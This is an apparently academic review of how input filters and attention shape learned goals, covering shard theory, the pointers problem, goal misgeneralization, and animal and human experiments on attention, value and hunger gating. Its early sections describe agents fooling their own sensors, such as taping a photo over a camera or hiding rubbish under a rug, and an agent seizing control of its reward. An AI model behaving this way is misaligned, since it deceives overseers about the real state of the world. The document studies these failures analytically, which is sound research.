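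Byrnes sees no reason to give words a special role. People can value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, and inner speech plays a larger part in some minds than in others. Byrnes also considers impressing one's friends as basic a reward as eating. Millidge replied that "linguistic" was meant to cover abstract concepts in general, and that people pursue status largely through such concepts. They still differ mainly on how large a role culture plays.

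### Changing the filter but not the reward

None of these writers set out to predict the effects of input filters, so the predictions have to be inferred. Suppose the baby's juice comes in a red, round pouch, and the baby wears glasses that make red look like every other colour. The juice still tastes the same.

Shard theory implies that the baby will come to seek round things, because it represents roundness when the juice arrives. If someone later removes the glasses, the preference should tend to persist as long as roundness still leads to juice.

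Byrnes's account leads to the same answer here, but only because taste supplies the reward. If the steering system computes a reward from visual input, such as a smiling face, distorting glasses may change the reward as well as the observation. To hold the reward fixed, an experimenter would have to filter the signals after the inputs to the two systems split, for instance on their way into the cortex or into a particular assessor. Maze agents avoid this complication because the software gives the reward when the agent reaches the line, however badly the line shows up in the picture.

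On Millidge's account, unrewarded experiences also affect what a child wants. Stories that pair red with good things could move "red" closer to "good" in the child's model. Filtering out those stories could then change what the child wants, even if every rewarded moment stayed the same. The simple credit rule predicts no such effect because its signals are fixed. Shard theory allows for some effect, since unrewarded experience helps build the concepts that later receive credit. An experiment comparing shard theory with Millidge's account would therefore need to measure how large the effect is.

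All these accounts imply that a filter can influence which goal forms. But they don't give values equivalent to x₁ and x₂ for a particular baby or network, so we can't use these accounts to predict what it will choose.

### Wanting the picture or wanting the room

An agent that pursues red might be after the sight of red, or after red things in the world, whether or not it sees them. Turner has argued that any reward that grades only what the agent sees at the moment fails because of this difference. Even a wise and patient judge who scored every image from the agent's camera would have to give identical images the same score. A black image could come from a safe room at night or from a disaster, and an image of people dying could be real or an expert fake.

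Whether such a reward works therefore depends on what the agent can do. A designer who wants a robot to gather blue blocks might reward it for blue in its view. This could work if the robot can only move blocks, and fail if it can also reach blue paint. Turner notes that the problem may ease when observations are rich. It disappears when the agent observes the complete state, at least in the finite, deterministic worlds the relevant theorem covers. Designers can also grade whole sequences of observations instead of single views.

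A cleaning robot with a camera illustrates the difference. It starts in an untidy room, and achieving its goal is worth 1. Cleaning works 90% of the time, and the effort subtracts 0.3. Taping a photograph of a tidy room over the lens always works, and the effort subtracts 0.05.

| What the robot wants | Value of cleaning | Value of taping up the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of a tidy room | 0.6 | 0.95 |
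| A tidy room | 0.6 | −0.05 |

If training never includes a photograph, both robots clean. Once a photograph is available, the picture-seeking robot covers the camera lens with it. The designer could install more cameras, each of which would need its own photograph. With nine or more cameras, covering them all takes so much effort that even the picture-seeking robot prefers to clean. It would then behave as the designer intended, as long as it had no easier way to cover the cameras.

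Covering the lens with a black cloth is a poor way to tell the two robots apart, because both have a reason to remove it. One wants to see a tidy room, and the other needs to find out whether to clean. If a visitor tapes the photograph of the tidy room over the lens, a robot with no memory and no other sensor will do nothing, whatever its goal, because it sees the same thing it would see in a tidy room. To act on a goal about the room itself, it has to remember the mess or detect it some other way.

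### The pointers problem

A robot that has a goal about the room may still have the wrong idea of "tidy". In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which are things a person infers using their model of the world and does not directly observe, such as trees and other people's happiness. Wentworth treats a person as an idealized agent that chooses actions to maximize E[u(X)], where X is the variables in the person's own model, u is how much the person values them, and E is the average under that model's probabilities.

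People care about the true values of these variables, not only about their estimates. They want strangers they will never meet to be happy, whether or not they find out. But some of the variables may correspond to nothing. A person can want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what a helpful machine should do about that wish. "Tree" is easier, because it picks out a repeating pattern that even an alien with a very different model could find useful for prediction. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that the name also covers several related problems.

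Wentworth sees a dilemma for any machine that tries to help a person. If it adopts the person's model of the world, it also adopts that model's mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. The problem remains when a machine learns from people's reactions to pictures. Suppose it shows people images from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They will rank a world lower if they see mass graves on the news but overlook a genocide that no image shows, so the machine may conclude that people want killings hidden.

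The cleaning robot could fail in a similar way. If its camera never shows what is under the rug, it may learn the goal of keeping the visible floor clear. Because that goal is about the floor itself, covering the lens would not achieve it, but sweeping rubbish under the rug would. A second camera under the rug would let the robot represent the difference between hiding rubbish and removing it, but its goal might not change.

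Byrnes makes a related argument that an agent can want only what its own model has a concept for. One suggestion in the discussion of Byrnes's work is to withhold the reward signal from the agent's inputs, so that it never forms a concept of its reward and never tries to seize control of it. The suggestion came with a warning that it would stop working if the agent managed to inspect its own memory.

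### When training cannot separate two goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state formally what the robot's training leaves open. They describe an environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which, what the agent observes before it decides, and what determines its utility. Training covers a set S of versions of this environment, each with its own probabilities. The training is ambiguous between the designer's objective U and another objective Ũ if, for every version σ in S,

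argmax_π E[U | σ, π] = argmax_π E[Ũ | σ, π],

meaning that the same policies π are optimal for both. The two objectives may assign different numbers, provided they agree on which policies are best. For the robot without photographs, both goals recommend cleaning when the picture shows a mess and resting when it doesn't.

The lemma also requires that, in at least one version of the environment, every policy that is best for Ũ does far worse on U than the best available policy. The photograph is such a case, since covering the lens scores −0.05 on the designer's objective and cleaning scores 0.6. Under these conditions, a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal throughout S may produce one that misgeneralizes its goal outside S.

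The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every version of the environment. Because the training is ambiguous, this agent's policies are also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may produce it. In the version where the objectives diverge, it competently pursues Ũ and does badly on U. Collecting more rewards from the same training versions would not help, because an agent with the intended goal would do no better in them.

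Much of the conclusion depends on the assumption that the method may produce any optimal agent. Friedl and colleagues call such a method indifferent, and they define indifference relative to what the developers know. The simple credit rule is not indifferent for someone who knows the signal strengths. With colour at 1 and shape at 0.5, it always ends with values of 0.8 for colour and 0.2 for shape, so that person could rule out an agent that prefers shape. The lemma therefore shows that rewards alone can't exclude misgeneralization, but not how probable it is. Filters and other biases of the learner could still influence which agent the method produces.

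The lemma also assumes perfect performance in training. When red predicts a cross only 95% of the time, seeking crosses earns slightly more reward than seeking red, so the lemma doesn't apply. Real training can still stop short of the optimum and leave the agent seeking red.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from versions of the environment to policies, which implies a less obvious assumption that the agent knows which version it is in. An ordinary maze agent doesn't have this information, so if it receives only shape, it can't seek red. The agent in the lemma could still seek red, because it would switch from crosses to rings on learning that rings are now the red objects. Removing a feature from the input therefore gives less protection against an agent that can get the same information another way.

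The paper sets the pointers problem aside by assuming that developers and agent share one set of variables. Training can therefore fail to separate two goals even when they agree on what "tidy" means. The cleaning robot's designer could separate the goals by making photographs available in some training runs and rewarding the robot according to the actual state of the room. The designer would first have to think of the photograph, and would need a way to check the room that doesn't depend on the robot's camera.

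## Behavioural experiments on attention, value and sensory coding

Under the simple credit rule, strong signals gain more value than weak ones that predict reward equally well. Attention is a convenient way to change a signal's strength in a living learner without changing the reward, so psychologists have used it to test whether filters affect what people and rats learn to value. Other researchers have changed the reward tied to a stimulus and measured how precisely people and mice then perceive it.

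### Attention in the learning rule

The rule that shares a single prediction error among all the features present is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Leong and colleagues added attention to it. In their version, an object S has one feature in each of several dimensions d, such as colour or shape, and its value is

V(S) = Σ φ(d) v(d, S).

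Here v(d, S) is the learned value of the object's feature in dimension d, and φ(d) is the share of attention that the dimension receives. The shares add up to 1. When the learner chooses an object and gets reward r, the prediction error is δ = r − V(S), and the value of each of the object's features changes by

Δv(d, S) = η φ(d) δ,

where η is the learning rate. If all dimensions receive equal attention, this is the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule.

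Suppose someone chooses an object with three features that have been paired with reward equally often. Their attention is split 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 among the features, the learning rate is 0.3 and the prediction error is 1. The most attended feature gains 0.24 in value and the others gain 0.03 each. At the next choice, attention also weights these gains, so the most attended feature adds 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192 to the object's value and each of the others adds 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. An eightfold difference in attention therefore produces a 64-fold difference in influence on the object's value. If attention later spreads evenly across the features, the difference in influence falls to eightfold.

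The shared prediction error also produces blocking, in which an established predictor prevents learning about a new one. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in the 1960s with rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise. When a light later accompanied the noise, the rats learned little about the light.

In the attention-weighted rule, blocking holds only while attention stays on the old predictor. For example, a face with a learned value of 1.25 that receives 0.8 of a person's attention predicts a reward of exactly 1. If a landmark now appears with the face and the reward is still 1, the landmark gains no value. But if 0.8 of the person's attention moves to the landmark and the face keeps only 0.1, the predicted reward drops to 0.125, leaving an error of 0.875. With a learning rate of 0.3, the landmark then gains 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.21 from a single reward. A shift of attention can therefore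 let a learner pick up a feature it would otherwise have ignored, even though the rewards have not changed.

### Measuring attention during learning

Leong and colleagues tested the rule by showing 25 people three compound pictures at a time, each combining a famous face, a famous landmark and a common tool. In each game of 25 choices, choosing a picture with one particular feature, such as a wrench, gave a 75% chance of a reward, while choosing a picture without it gave a 25% chance. People knew when a new game started but not which feature mattered, and they mastered fewer than half of the games.

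An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at the faces, landmarks and tools. The researchers also estimated attention from brain activity recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), using a program they had trained on a separate task in which they told people what to attend to. In that task, the program identified the attended dimension 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The eye-tracking and fMRI measures correlated only moderately (0.34), so the researchers multiplied them to get a combined estimate.

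They then compared four versions of the learning rule, in which attention affected choice, learning, both or neither. They fitted each version to all but one of a person's games and used it to predict the choices in the remaining game. The version in which attention affected both choice and learning best predicted the choices of 21 of the 25 people. It also did best in the games that people never mastered, so the result doesn't just reflect people looking at a feature they had already identified.

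The experiment does not show that attention caused the learning, because people were free to look where they liked. Someone who suspects that wrenches bring rewards will look at the tools and also attribute a reward to them, so the suspicion could cause both.

Rats gave a similar result. In *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025), Bähner, Popov and colleagues measured attention by where a rat turned its head. Each trial presented a light and a sound, and the rat had to learn by trial and error which rule earned food, such as pressing the lever under the light or always pressing the left lever. The model version in which attention affected both choice and learning predicted behaviour best in all 29 rats.

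The rats seemed to test simple rules one after another, each for about 14 trials, and when they found the correct one, their performance typically jumped within a single trial. They seemed to test rules this way even when rewards were random. How soon a rat first tried the correct rule helped predict how soon it learned.

If rats learn this way, the goal they learn could depend heavily on what they notice first. If the light and the sound always indicated the same lever, a rat that tried following the light would earn food every time and have no reason to test the sound. Bähner and colleagues did not run this version, but it would have the same kind of ambiguity as the yellow line in the maze.

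### Directing attention

Experimenters can rule out a common cause by telling people what to attend to. In Vartak and colleagues' icon experiment, people learned the correct button for the attended icons but could only guess for the ignored ones. Participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, so the ignored icons were just as visible. Every icon was new when training began, so no established predictor could have blocked learning about the ignored icons at the start. Without a difference in attention, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would have divided the credit equally between the attended and ignored icons.

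The size of the reward had surprisingly little effect on how fast people learned. They learned icons worth no points as quickly as icons worth 10, probably because being correct was satisfying in itself. When they later searched for the ignored icons that had predicted a button, they tended to report that the icon was absent. Vartak and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to suppress these icons, not just overlook them.

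Attending to an object may not be enough, though, if the learner attends to the wrong feature of it. In *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered online experiment, fixing their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. They recruited 160 people and analysed the results of 153. Each display contained a diamond and five circles, and participants had to report whether the line inside the diamond was horizontal or vertical. On most trials, one of the circles was coloured. Trials with one colour were worth ten times as many points as trials with the other. Faster answers earned more, so people lost more points when the high-value colour distracted them. The researchers did not tell participants what the colours meant.

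Two to four times in each block of 48 trials, people also answered a question about the coloured circle they had just seen. One group of 77 reported its colour, and the other, of 76, reported which side of the screen it had been on. Both groups answered about 95% of these questions correctly.

Value-driven capture in this task is the extra delay when the distractor has the high-value colour rather than the low-value one. It was 10.4 milliseconds in the group that reported colour (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 16.8) and 1.2 milliseconds in the group that reported location (95% confidence interval −5.3 to 7.6). The low-value colour slowed people by about 44 milliseconds compared with displays that had no coloured circle, with no reliable difference between the groups. Both groups therefore seem to have noticed the coloured circle, but only the group that had to keep track of its colour showed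 clear signs of linking that colour with reward. Blocking can't explain the difference, because the circle's location was random and did not predict the points.

People who knew more about the link between colour and points showed more capture. But the groups had similar knowledge of this link, and their capture still differed after Garre-Frutos and colleagues adjusted for that knowledge. The adjusted capture was 7.2 milliseconds in the colour group and −0.9 milliseconds in the location group.

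The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups is modest. The preregistered one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.025, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The researchers also pooled their results with earlier experiments that used nearly the same task. In the pooled data, capture averaged 12.4 milliseconds when instructions or the task directed people to the colour and 2.2 milliseconds otherwise, and the interval for the smaller figure included zero. They had not preregistered this pooling, but it makes a chance result less likely.

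Memory may explain part of the effect. The questions came after the points appeared, so people in the colour group had a reason to keep the colour in mind as the reward arrived. This would fit Byrnes's assumption that whatever thought is active when the training signal arrives gets the credit.

### Capture by colours that never mattered

Other experiments have found that features can capture people's attention even when they had no reason to attend to them. In *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, Bucker and Theeuwes (2016) had people watch a small cross and press a key whenever it rotated. Between rotations, coloured shapes appeared, and people received 10 cents after one colour and 1 cent after the other, whatever they did. The money then stopped, and the same colours appeared as distractors while people searched for a shape that differed from the rest.

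The researchers ran two experiments and analysed 24 people in each. When the coloured shapes had appeared away from the cross, people later answered 80% of trials correctly with the high-value colour and 82% with the low-value colour (p = 0.040), but their speeds did not differ reliably. When the shapes had appeared at the centre, people later took 729 milliseconds with the high-value colour and 720 with the low-value colour (p = 0.032), but their accuracy did not differ reliably. A combined measure of speed and accuracy showed an effect in both experiments, though neither experiment gives strong evidence alone.

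These results conflict less with the experiment by Garre-Frutos and colleagues than they first appear to, because a colour can be irrelevant to someone's task and still get their attention. In the experiment with central shapes, the colour appeared alone where people were already looking, and a payment followed a fraction of a second later. In the other experiment, it was the only colour among grey shapes. Bucker and Theeuwes therefore showed that a feature can gain value without being useful for a task, but not that it can gain value without attention.

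It would be an overstatement to call captured attention a learned goal, because people in these experiments were trying to find the diamond or the odd shape. In the 2026 experiment, they answered about 95% of the search trials correctly, and the valuable colour slowed the colour group by roughly 1.5%. Nobody offered them a choice between the two colours. Capture also fails the stricter standard that Alcaraz and colleagues applied to their rats, which counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends on the current value of its outcome. Garre-Frutos and colleagues cite studies in which capture persisted after the reward lost its value, lasted more than a year, or continued when looking at the distractor cancelled the reward.

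Attentional capture is better described as a lasting change in an input filter. It might affect what people choose by changing what they look at first, but a delay in visual search doesn't show that it does.

### Irrelevant features that affect choices

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by examining people's choices. In four preregistered experiments, people repeatedly chose between two coloured options to win coins, which were later converted into real money. In most of the experiments, the colour determined the chance of winning and the option's position, left or right, was random. The researchers told people this, sometimes with a story explaining why position didn't matter, and required everyone to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

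Position still influenced people's choices. To isolate this effect, the researchers looked at trials on which both colours differed from those on the previous trial, so the last outcome gave no useful information about either option. After winning a coin, people were about 4% more likely to choose the same side again than after winning nothing. In the first experiment, which had 504 participants, this happened with and without the story. Those who relied more on position made worse choices and earned less.

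The influence of position persisted in 158 people who practised on three consecutive days. When the researchers instead made position relevant and colour irrelevant, people gave some credit to colour. The effect was stronger in people with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

These results are a problem for any claim that people learn only about features they consider relevant. Vartak and colleagues found no learned link between ignored icons and buttons, while Ben-Artzi and colleagues found that people gave credit to a feature they knew to be useless. The findings may differ because of what people needed in order to act. They could press a button without using the ignored icons, but they had to select a coloured option's side to choose it.

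Vartak and colleagues discuss a theory that could account for both findings. In this theory, when a person selects a response, the brain areas involved send a signal back to earlier stages that marks the connections that contributed to the response. The prediction error then changes only the marked connections. Connections representing an ignored icon would not be marked, but those representing the side of a chosen option could be, because the side is part of the action. Models suggest that such a rule can be equivalent to backpropagation, the usual method of training deep networks. The behavioural results don't show that the brain works this way.

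These experiments show designers that telling a learner a feature is irrelevant filters it out only weakly if the learner still has to process it. People in the coin task understood their instructions, had a financial reason to follow them and practised a lot, but position still had some influence.

### Payoffs that change perception

The experiments so far concern how attention affects value. To study how value affects attention, researchers can keep the stimuli and correct answers the same and vary only the reward for each correct answer.

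*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* reports two experiments with a total of 86 people. On each trial, Schaffner and colleagues showed two striped patches and asked which was more diagonal. Patches close to horizontal or vertical appeared most often, as such edges do in natural scenes. In the accuracy condition, every correct answer earned 15 Swiss francs. In the reward condition, the payoff rose from 1 franc for choosing a horizontal or vertical patch to 46 francs for choosing a fully diagonal one. Total payoffs were nearly the same in both conditions, and choosing the more diagonal patch was always best.

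Efficient coding for accuracy alone favours the common orientations, while a reward-maximizing code should move some precision to the better-paid diagonal ones. The researchers modelled the precision J for orientation s as

J(s) ∝ k f(s)^q,

where f(s) is how common the orientation is, k is the total amount of resources and q controls how closely precision follows frequency. General improvement from practice would raise k, but moving precision towards rare orientations would lower q.

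During training in the reward condition, q fell by 0.29, with an uncertainty of 0.15, while k barely changed. By the end, q was 0.38 lower than in the accuracy condition. Horizontal and vertical patches were about 3.4 times as common as fully diagonal ones, so a fall of 0.29 cuts their advantage in precision by about 30%, whatever q was before.

The change carried over to a task with no payoffs for diagonality, in which people rotated a patch to match one they had just seen. After reward training, their estimates for diagonal orientations became more consistent relative to those for horizontal and vertical ones. One experiment trained 61 people at only two of four screen positions, and the shift appeared only at the trained positions. This suggests that training altered an early stage of vision, where cells respond to particular parts of the visual field, and didn't just teach people a new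 way to decide. Several of these comparisons were close to the usual threshold for statistical reliability, so their agreement is more persuasive than any one of them.

Schaffner and colleagues also trained artificial networks on the task. Each network passed the two images through an encoder that was penalised for the information it carried, and later layers made the choice. Networks trained for reward encoded diagonal orientations more precisely than networks trained for accuracy, as people had.

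In a further test, the researchers trained a network for accuracy, froze its encoder and retrained the later layers for reward. It still lost more reward than a network trained for reward from the start, however large they made the later layers. When they let the encoder change too, the gap disappeared. A filter formed for an old objective can therefore limit how well an agent meets a new one. The network with the frozen encoder still chose the more diagonal patch, but less precisely where it mattered, so its goal had not changed.

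Mice also adjust their precision to payoffs. *Rational inattention in mice* (Grujic, Brus and colleagues, 2022) tested an idea from economics that decision-makers do best to ignore information that isn't worth the effort of processing. Seven mice learned to compare two striped patches and turn a wheel to bring the more vertical one to the middle of a screen. They earned milkshake for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one.

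Each mouse experienced three payoff schemes, for 20 to 50 sessions each. Correct choices earned the same amount in one scheme, more for vertical patches in another and more for horizontal patches in the third. The patches came from the same distribution throughout. In the scheme that favoured horizontal patches, a mouse had to choose the patch associated with the smaller reward, because choosing the other earned nothing. This let the researchers separate the value of a patch from the rule for choosing it.

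The mice followed the rule in every scheme, but their precision changed with the rewards. They distinguished near-vertical patches relatively better when vertical patches earned more reward, and the pattern reversed when horizontal patches earned more. Precision in the equal-reward scheme fell in between. A model that let precision vary in this way fit the choices better than one with uniform precision, for every mouse and every scheme.

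Grujic and colleagues calculated that using the wrong allocation of precision for a scheme would lose around 10 to 20% of the reward. This estimate comes from their model, with values fitted to the mice, not from measured losses. They also inferred precision from the mice's choices, but a more flexible model that did not assume the best allocation gave the same ordering of the schemes.

The mice encoded horizontal patches less precisely overall than vertical ones, even though horizontal patches were the most common. This contradicts the simplest version of efficient coding. In the researchers' model, this allocation of precision is best when perception uses a lot of resources or when noise enters later in the decision. Knowing which stimuli are common is therefore not enough to predict how an animal will filter them.

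Value can also distort perception even when the distortion brings no benefit. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people judged whether a blended image contained more of a face or more of a scene. They earned money for accuracy, plus a bonus whenever the correct answer was a particular category, such as a face, regardless of what they reported. Their judgements still leaned towards the category linked to the bonus, although this bias could only reduce their earnings.

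### When attention and value reinforce each other

Leong and colleagues also measured how closely attention followed learned value. The dimension receiving the most attention contained the picture's highest-valued feature on 61% of trials, and on 72% of the trials when attention was most concentrated. People were more likely to shift their attention after several unrewarded choices. A model in which attention followed learned value explained the eye movements better than models based on recent choices or rewards alone. By the middle of a game, a person's attention depended partly on what they had already learned.

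Experimenters who assign attention or payoffs in advance know which came first, but their results combine the intervention's initial effect with any feedback that follows. The results do not show how much each contributed.

Feedback between attention and value can turn a small initial difference into a large one. Suppose two features always appear together with a reward of 1, both start with a value of zero, and the learning rate is 0.3. Attention starts at 60% for colour and 40% for shape, so after one reward their values are 0.18 and 0.12. If attention is then proportional to value, the split stays at 60 to 40. But if attention is proportional to the square of value, colour's share rises to 69% after one reward, 76% after two and 81% after three. The rewards and starting point are the same in both cases, so predicting the learner's eventual preference requires knowing how steeply its attention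 rises with value.

Attention might also work against a feature that an animal favoured early in learning. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend to the features that best predict reward, which would help the early favourite remain favoured. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals attend to the features they are most uncertain about, which would give a neglected feature another chance. Both theories have experimental support. One suggestion is that animals do both, attending to good predictors when choosing and to uncertain features when learning from the outcome. Leong and colleagues found some evidence that attention differs between these two moments, but they showed each outcome for only half a second, and their task was poorly suited to testing the Pearce-Hall theory.

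Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that a theory in which goals shape learning and learning shapes goals can become somewhat circular. They suggest that the circularity may be real and could help explain habits and addiction. In experiments, this circularity makes a filter imposed only at the start of training a different intervention from one kept throughout. After the initial filter is removed, learned value can take over and strengthen or undo the bias it created, whereas a permanent filter keeps limiting what the learner can use.

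## Brain recordings and interventions on gating in mice

In behavioural experiments, researchers have to infer a filter from choices and reaction times. In mice, they can also record the neurons involved and switch some of them on or off, which changes the filter without changing the animal's surroundings. They have traced two gates in some detail, one controlled by hunger and the other by a task rule.

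### How hunger gates the sight of food

AgRP neurons are hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, which is part of what Byrnes calls the steering system. They become active when a mouse lacks food, and switching them on makes a full mouse eat.

In *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex*, Livneh, Ramesh and colleagues (2017) studied how these neurons affect the insular cortex, a region that receives signals about the state of the body. They used a tiny periscope to watch individual insular neurons while mice looked at images, some of which signalled food. In hungry mice, the food images activated a particular group of insular neurons. Once the mice had eaten their fill, the same images no longer activated that group. According to Harvard Medical School's *The Hunger Gates*, the mice needed these insular neurons to respond to food cues.

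The researchers then switched on the AgRP hunger neurons in full mice. The hungry pattern returned in the insular cortex, and the mice sought food again. The researchers had not expected these neurons to override fullness signals so completely, because those signals also reach the insular cortex. The intervention shows that the hunger neurons cause the change, which recordings of hungry and full mice could not have shown.

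Livneh and colleagues traced signals from the AgRP neurons to the paraventricular thalamus, a relay involved in motivation. From there, the signals go to the basolateral amygdala, which researchers think updates the value of food cues, and then to the insular cortex.

A hunger hormone can also affect eating prompted by cues more than eating in general. In *Ghrelin Drives Food Intake by Attentional Bias Toward Food Cues*, Poelman, Le May and colleagues (2026) taught mice to poke their noses into a lit port to get a pellet. Injections of ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, made the mice eat more when the light signalled food, but not when pellets were freely available without the light. A 22-hour fast made them eat more in both situations. The final analysis included only eight male mice, and ghrelin also made them poke before the light came on. Some of the effect may therefore be impulsiveness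 or general eagerness rather than attentional bias toward food cues.

### Dopamine responses to food and water

Hunger might make every reward more attractive, or only food. To test which, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues trained 11 mice with two tones in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025). After one tone, a mouse could get food by poking its nose into one port within five seconds, and after the other it could get water from a second port. The mice were mildly deprived of both food and water during training, so they had no reason to learn one tone better than the other.

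The researchers then withheld either food or water overnight and tested the mice on 50 trials, with the two tones in random order. They also recorded the combined activity of dopamine neurons in 11 mice, using a protein that glows when neurons are active. The table gives the peak activity after each tone, in standard deviations above its usual level.

| Mice short of | Food trials completed | Water trials completed | Dopamine peak after food tone | Dopamine peak after water tone |
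|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 68.4% | 28.8% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Water | 28.3% | 69.9% | 4.4 | 8.4 |

The mice and their dopamine neurons still responded to the tone that signaled the reward the mice did not need. Hunger and thirst therefore changed the strength of the responses without filtering out either tone.

The combined signal could have come from separate food and water neurons, so Mamaligas and colleagues also recorded individual cells. In mice short of food, 72% of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, as did 62% of 69 in mice short of water, so most of these neurons are not specialised for one need. If hunger simply made them more excitable, they should respond more strongly to both tones, so the researchers think the selection happens earlier, in the pathways that bring them information about each cue.

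Artificial hunger had the same selective effect. When the researchers switched on the AgRP neurons of five mice that had eaten and drunk freely, the mice completed 64.8% of food trials, up from 21.9%. The average dopamine response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 standard deviations, and the response to the water tone did not change reliably. This comparison used 33 neurons without artificial hunger and 56 with it. The statistical test treated each neuron as independent, but neurons from the same mouse tend to behave alike, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent neurons would provide. The researchers could not reliably track the same neurons from day to day.

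Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, investigated how the signal reaches the dopamine neurons. AgRP neurons don't connect directly to dopamine neurons, but switching on the AgRP neurons reduced the rate of inhibitory signals arriving at the dopamine neurons by 53% (95% confidence interval 19 to 73%). This did not raise the average dopamine level when there was nothing to respond to, but it made the dopamine response much larger than usual when food appeared and reduced the response to cocaine.

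This selectivity is puzzling, because weaker inhibition should make a broadly responsive neuron react more to everything. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that the AgRP neurons may affect only dopamine neurons that specialise in food, or may increase the influence of food signals on neurons that respond to many rewards. The recordings by Mamaligas and colleagues favour the second explanation, though they compared only food and water.

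Hunger also seems to reach the dopamine gate by a different route from the one it takes to the insular cortex. Bacharach and colleagues separately stimulated six of the AgRP neurons' outputs. Stimulating the output to the paraventricular hypothalamus raised the dopamine response to food the most, while stimulating the output to the paraventricular thalamus, the first step towards the insular cortex, raised it only modestly. Hunger therefore acts on several filters at once, so blocking one might not remove hunger's influence on choice.

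### How a task rule gates sight and sound

In *Prefrontal Cortex Regulates Sensory Filtering through a Basal Ganglia-to-Thalamus Pathway* (2019), Nakajima, Schmitt and Halassa trained mice to switch between following a light and following a sound. Earlier work in Halassa's laboratory had shown that the visual part of the thalamus becomes less active when a mouse attends to sound. Most sensory information passes through the thalamus on its way to the cortex, so this gating happens early in sensory processing. The prefrontal cortex seemed to control the gating, but it has no direct connection to the sensory thalamus.

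To find the route, the researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex's connections to one target after another. Mice needed the connection to the striatum to suppress vision while attending to sound, according to the McGovern Institute's *How we tune out distractions*. The striatum is the main input to the basal ganglia, a group of structures better known for controlling movement. The striatum sends signals to the globus pallidus, which connects to the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus.

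In the simplest account of this circuit, the prefrontal cortex excites the striatum, which inhibits the globus pallidus. The globus pallidus normally inhibits the reticular nucleus, so quieting it lets the reticular nucleus suppress the visual thalamus. A parallel circuit suppresses sound when the mouse attends to the light. Nakajima and colleagues found that the pathway selects one sense mainly by suppressing the other, and that mice also use it to reduce background noise within a single sense.

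The link from the globus pallidus to the reticular nucleus may be more complicated than this account suggests. Chang and Paz (2026), in *A non-canonical pallidothalamic pathway for motor control*, found that signals from the globus pallidus inhibit the front of the reticular nucleus but excite the back. Where they excite it, inhibiting the globus pallidus would weaken the suppression of the thalamus, the opposite of what the account predicts. Chang and Paz studied movement, not attention, so their result does not overturn the finding that mice need the prefrontal connection to the striatum. But it makes it harder to predict from a wiring diagram alone whether a sensory gate will open or close.

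### Holding a goal in mind

In *Thalamic amplification of cortical connectivity sustains attentional control*, Schmitt, Wimmer and colleagues (2017) recorded prefrontal neurons while mice remembered a rule until the light or sound arrived. They found that input from the mediodorsal thalamus, a region closely linked to the prefrontal cortex, strengthened the connections that sustained the rule. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems*, a review, adds that the prefrontal signals also depend on this part of the thalamus to start.

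The neuroscientists Michael Frank, Randall O'Reilly and David Badre have helped develop a theory of how the prefrontal cortex comes to hold one rule rather than another. Working memory has to keep its contents stable despite distractions, yet change them quickly when something important happens. In the theory, the basal ganglia do both by acting as a gate. They normally inhibit the thalamus, which keeps the gate closed and protects what the prefrontal cortex holds. When "Go" neurons in the striatum fire, they briefly lift this inhibition, and new information can replace the old. "NoGo" neurons oppose them and keep the gate closed.

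For example, a person might watch a stream of digits and letters. When the latest digit is a 1, they must respond to any X that comes right after an A. When it is a 2, they must respond to any Y that comes right after a B. They must remember that digit through many letters, while replacing the remembered letter each time a new one appears. This requires separate gates for the digit and the letter. The theory also includes an output gate, which controls which remembered item influences the next action.

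Reward prediction errors train the gates. A burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward strengthens the Go responses that came before it, so the system learns which information is worth holding. Because earlier rewards shape what the gate lets through, it could come to admit a proxy. Support for the theory comes largely from computer models and experiments on people, so it is a proposal about how brains hold goals, not a third circuit that researchers have traced in mice.

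### Selecting a goal and forming one

In the tone experiment, the mice knew what both tones meant before the researchers made them hungry or thirsty. The researchers alternated between withholding food and withholding water, and the tone that drew the stronger dopamine response changed with the need. The mice did not have to learn a new goal each time; their current need selected among cues they had already learned, just as the rule cue in the light-and-sound task selected between rules they already knew.

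Rats can learn about a reward before they need it. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. The researchers later let them choose between the compartments with no drinks available. Rats that lacked sodium preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt water, while the others preferred the one where they had drunk plain water. When the researchers swapped which rats lacked sodium, the preferences swapped too. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that rats work harder for salt when they lack sodium, even if they have never lacked it before.

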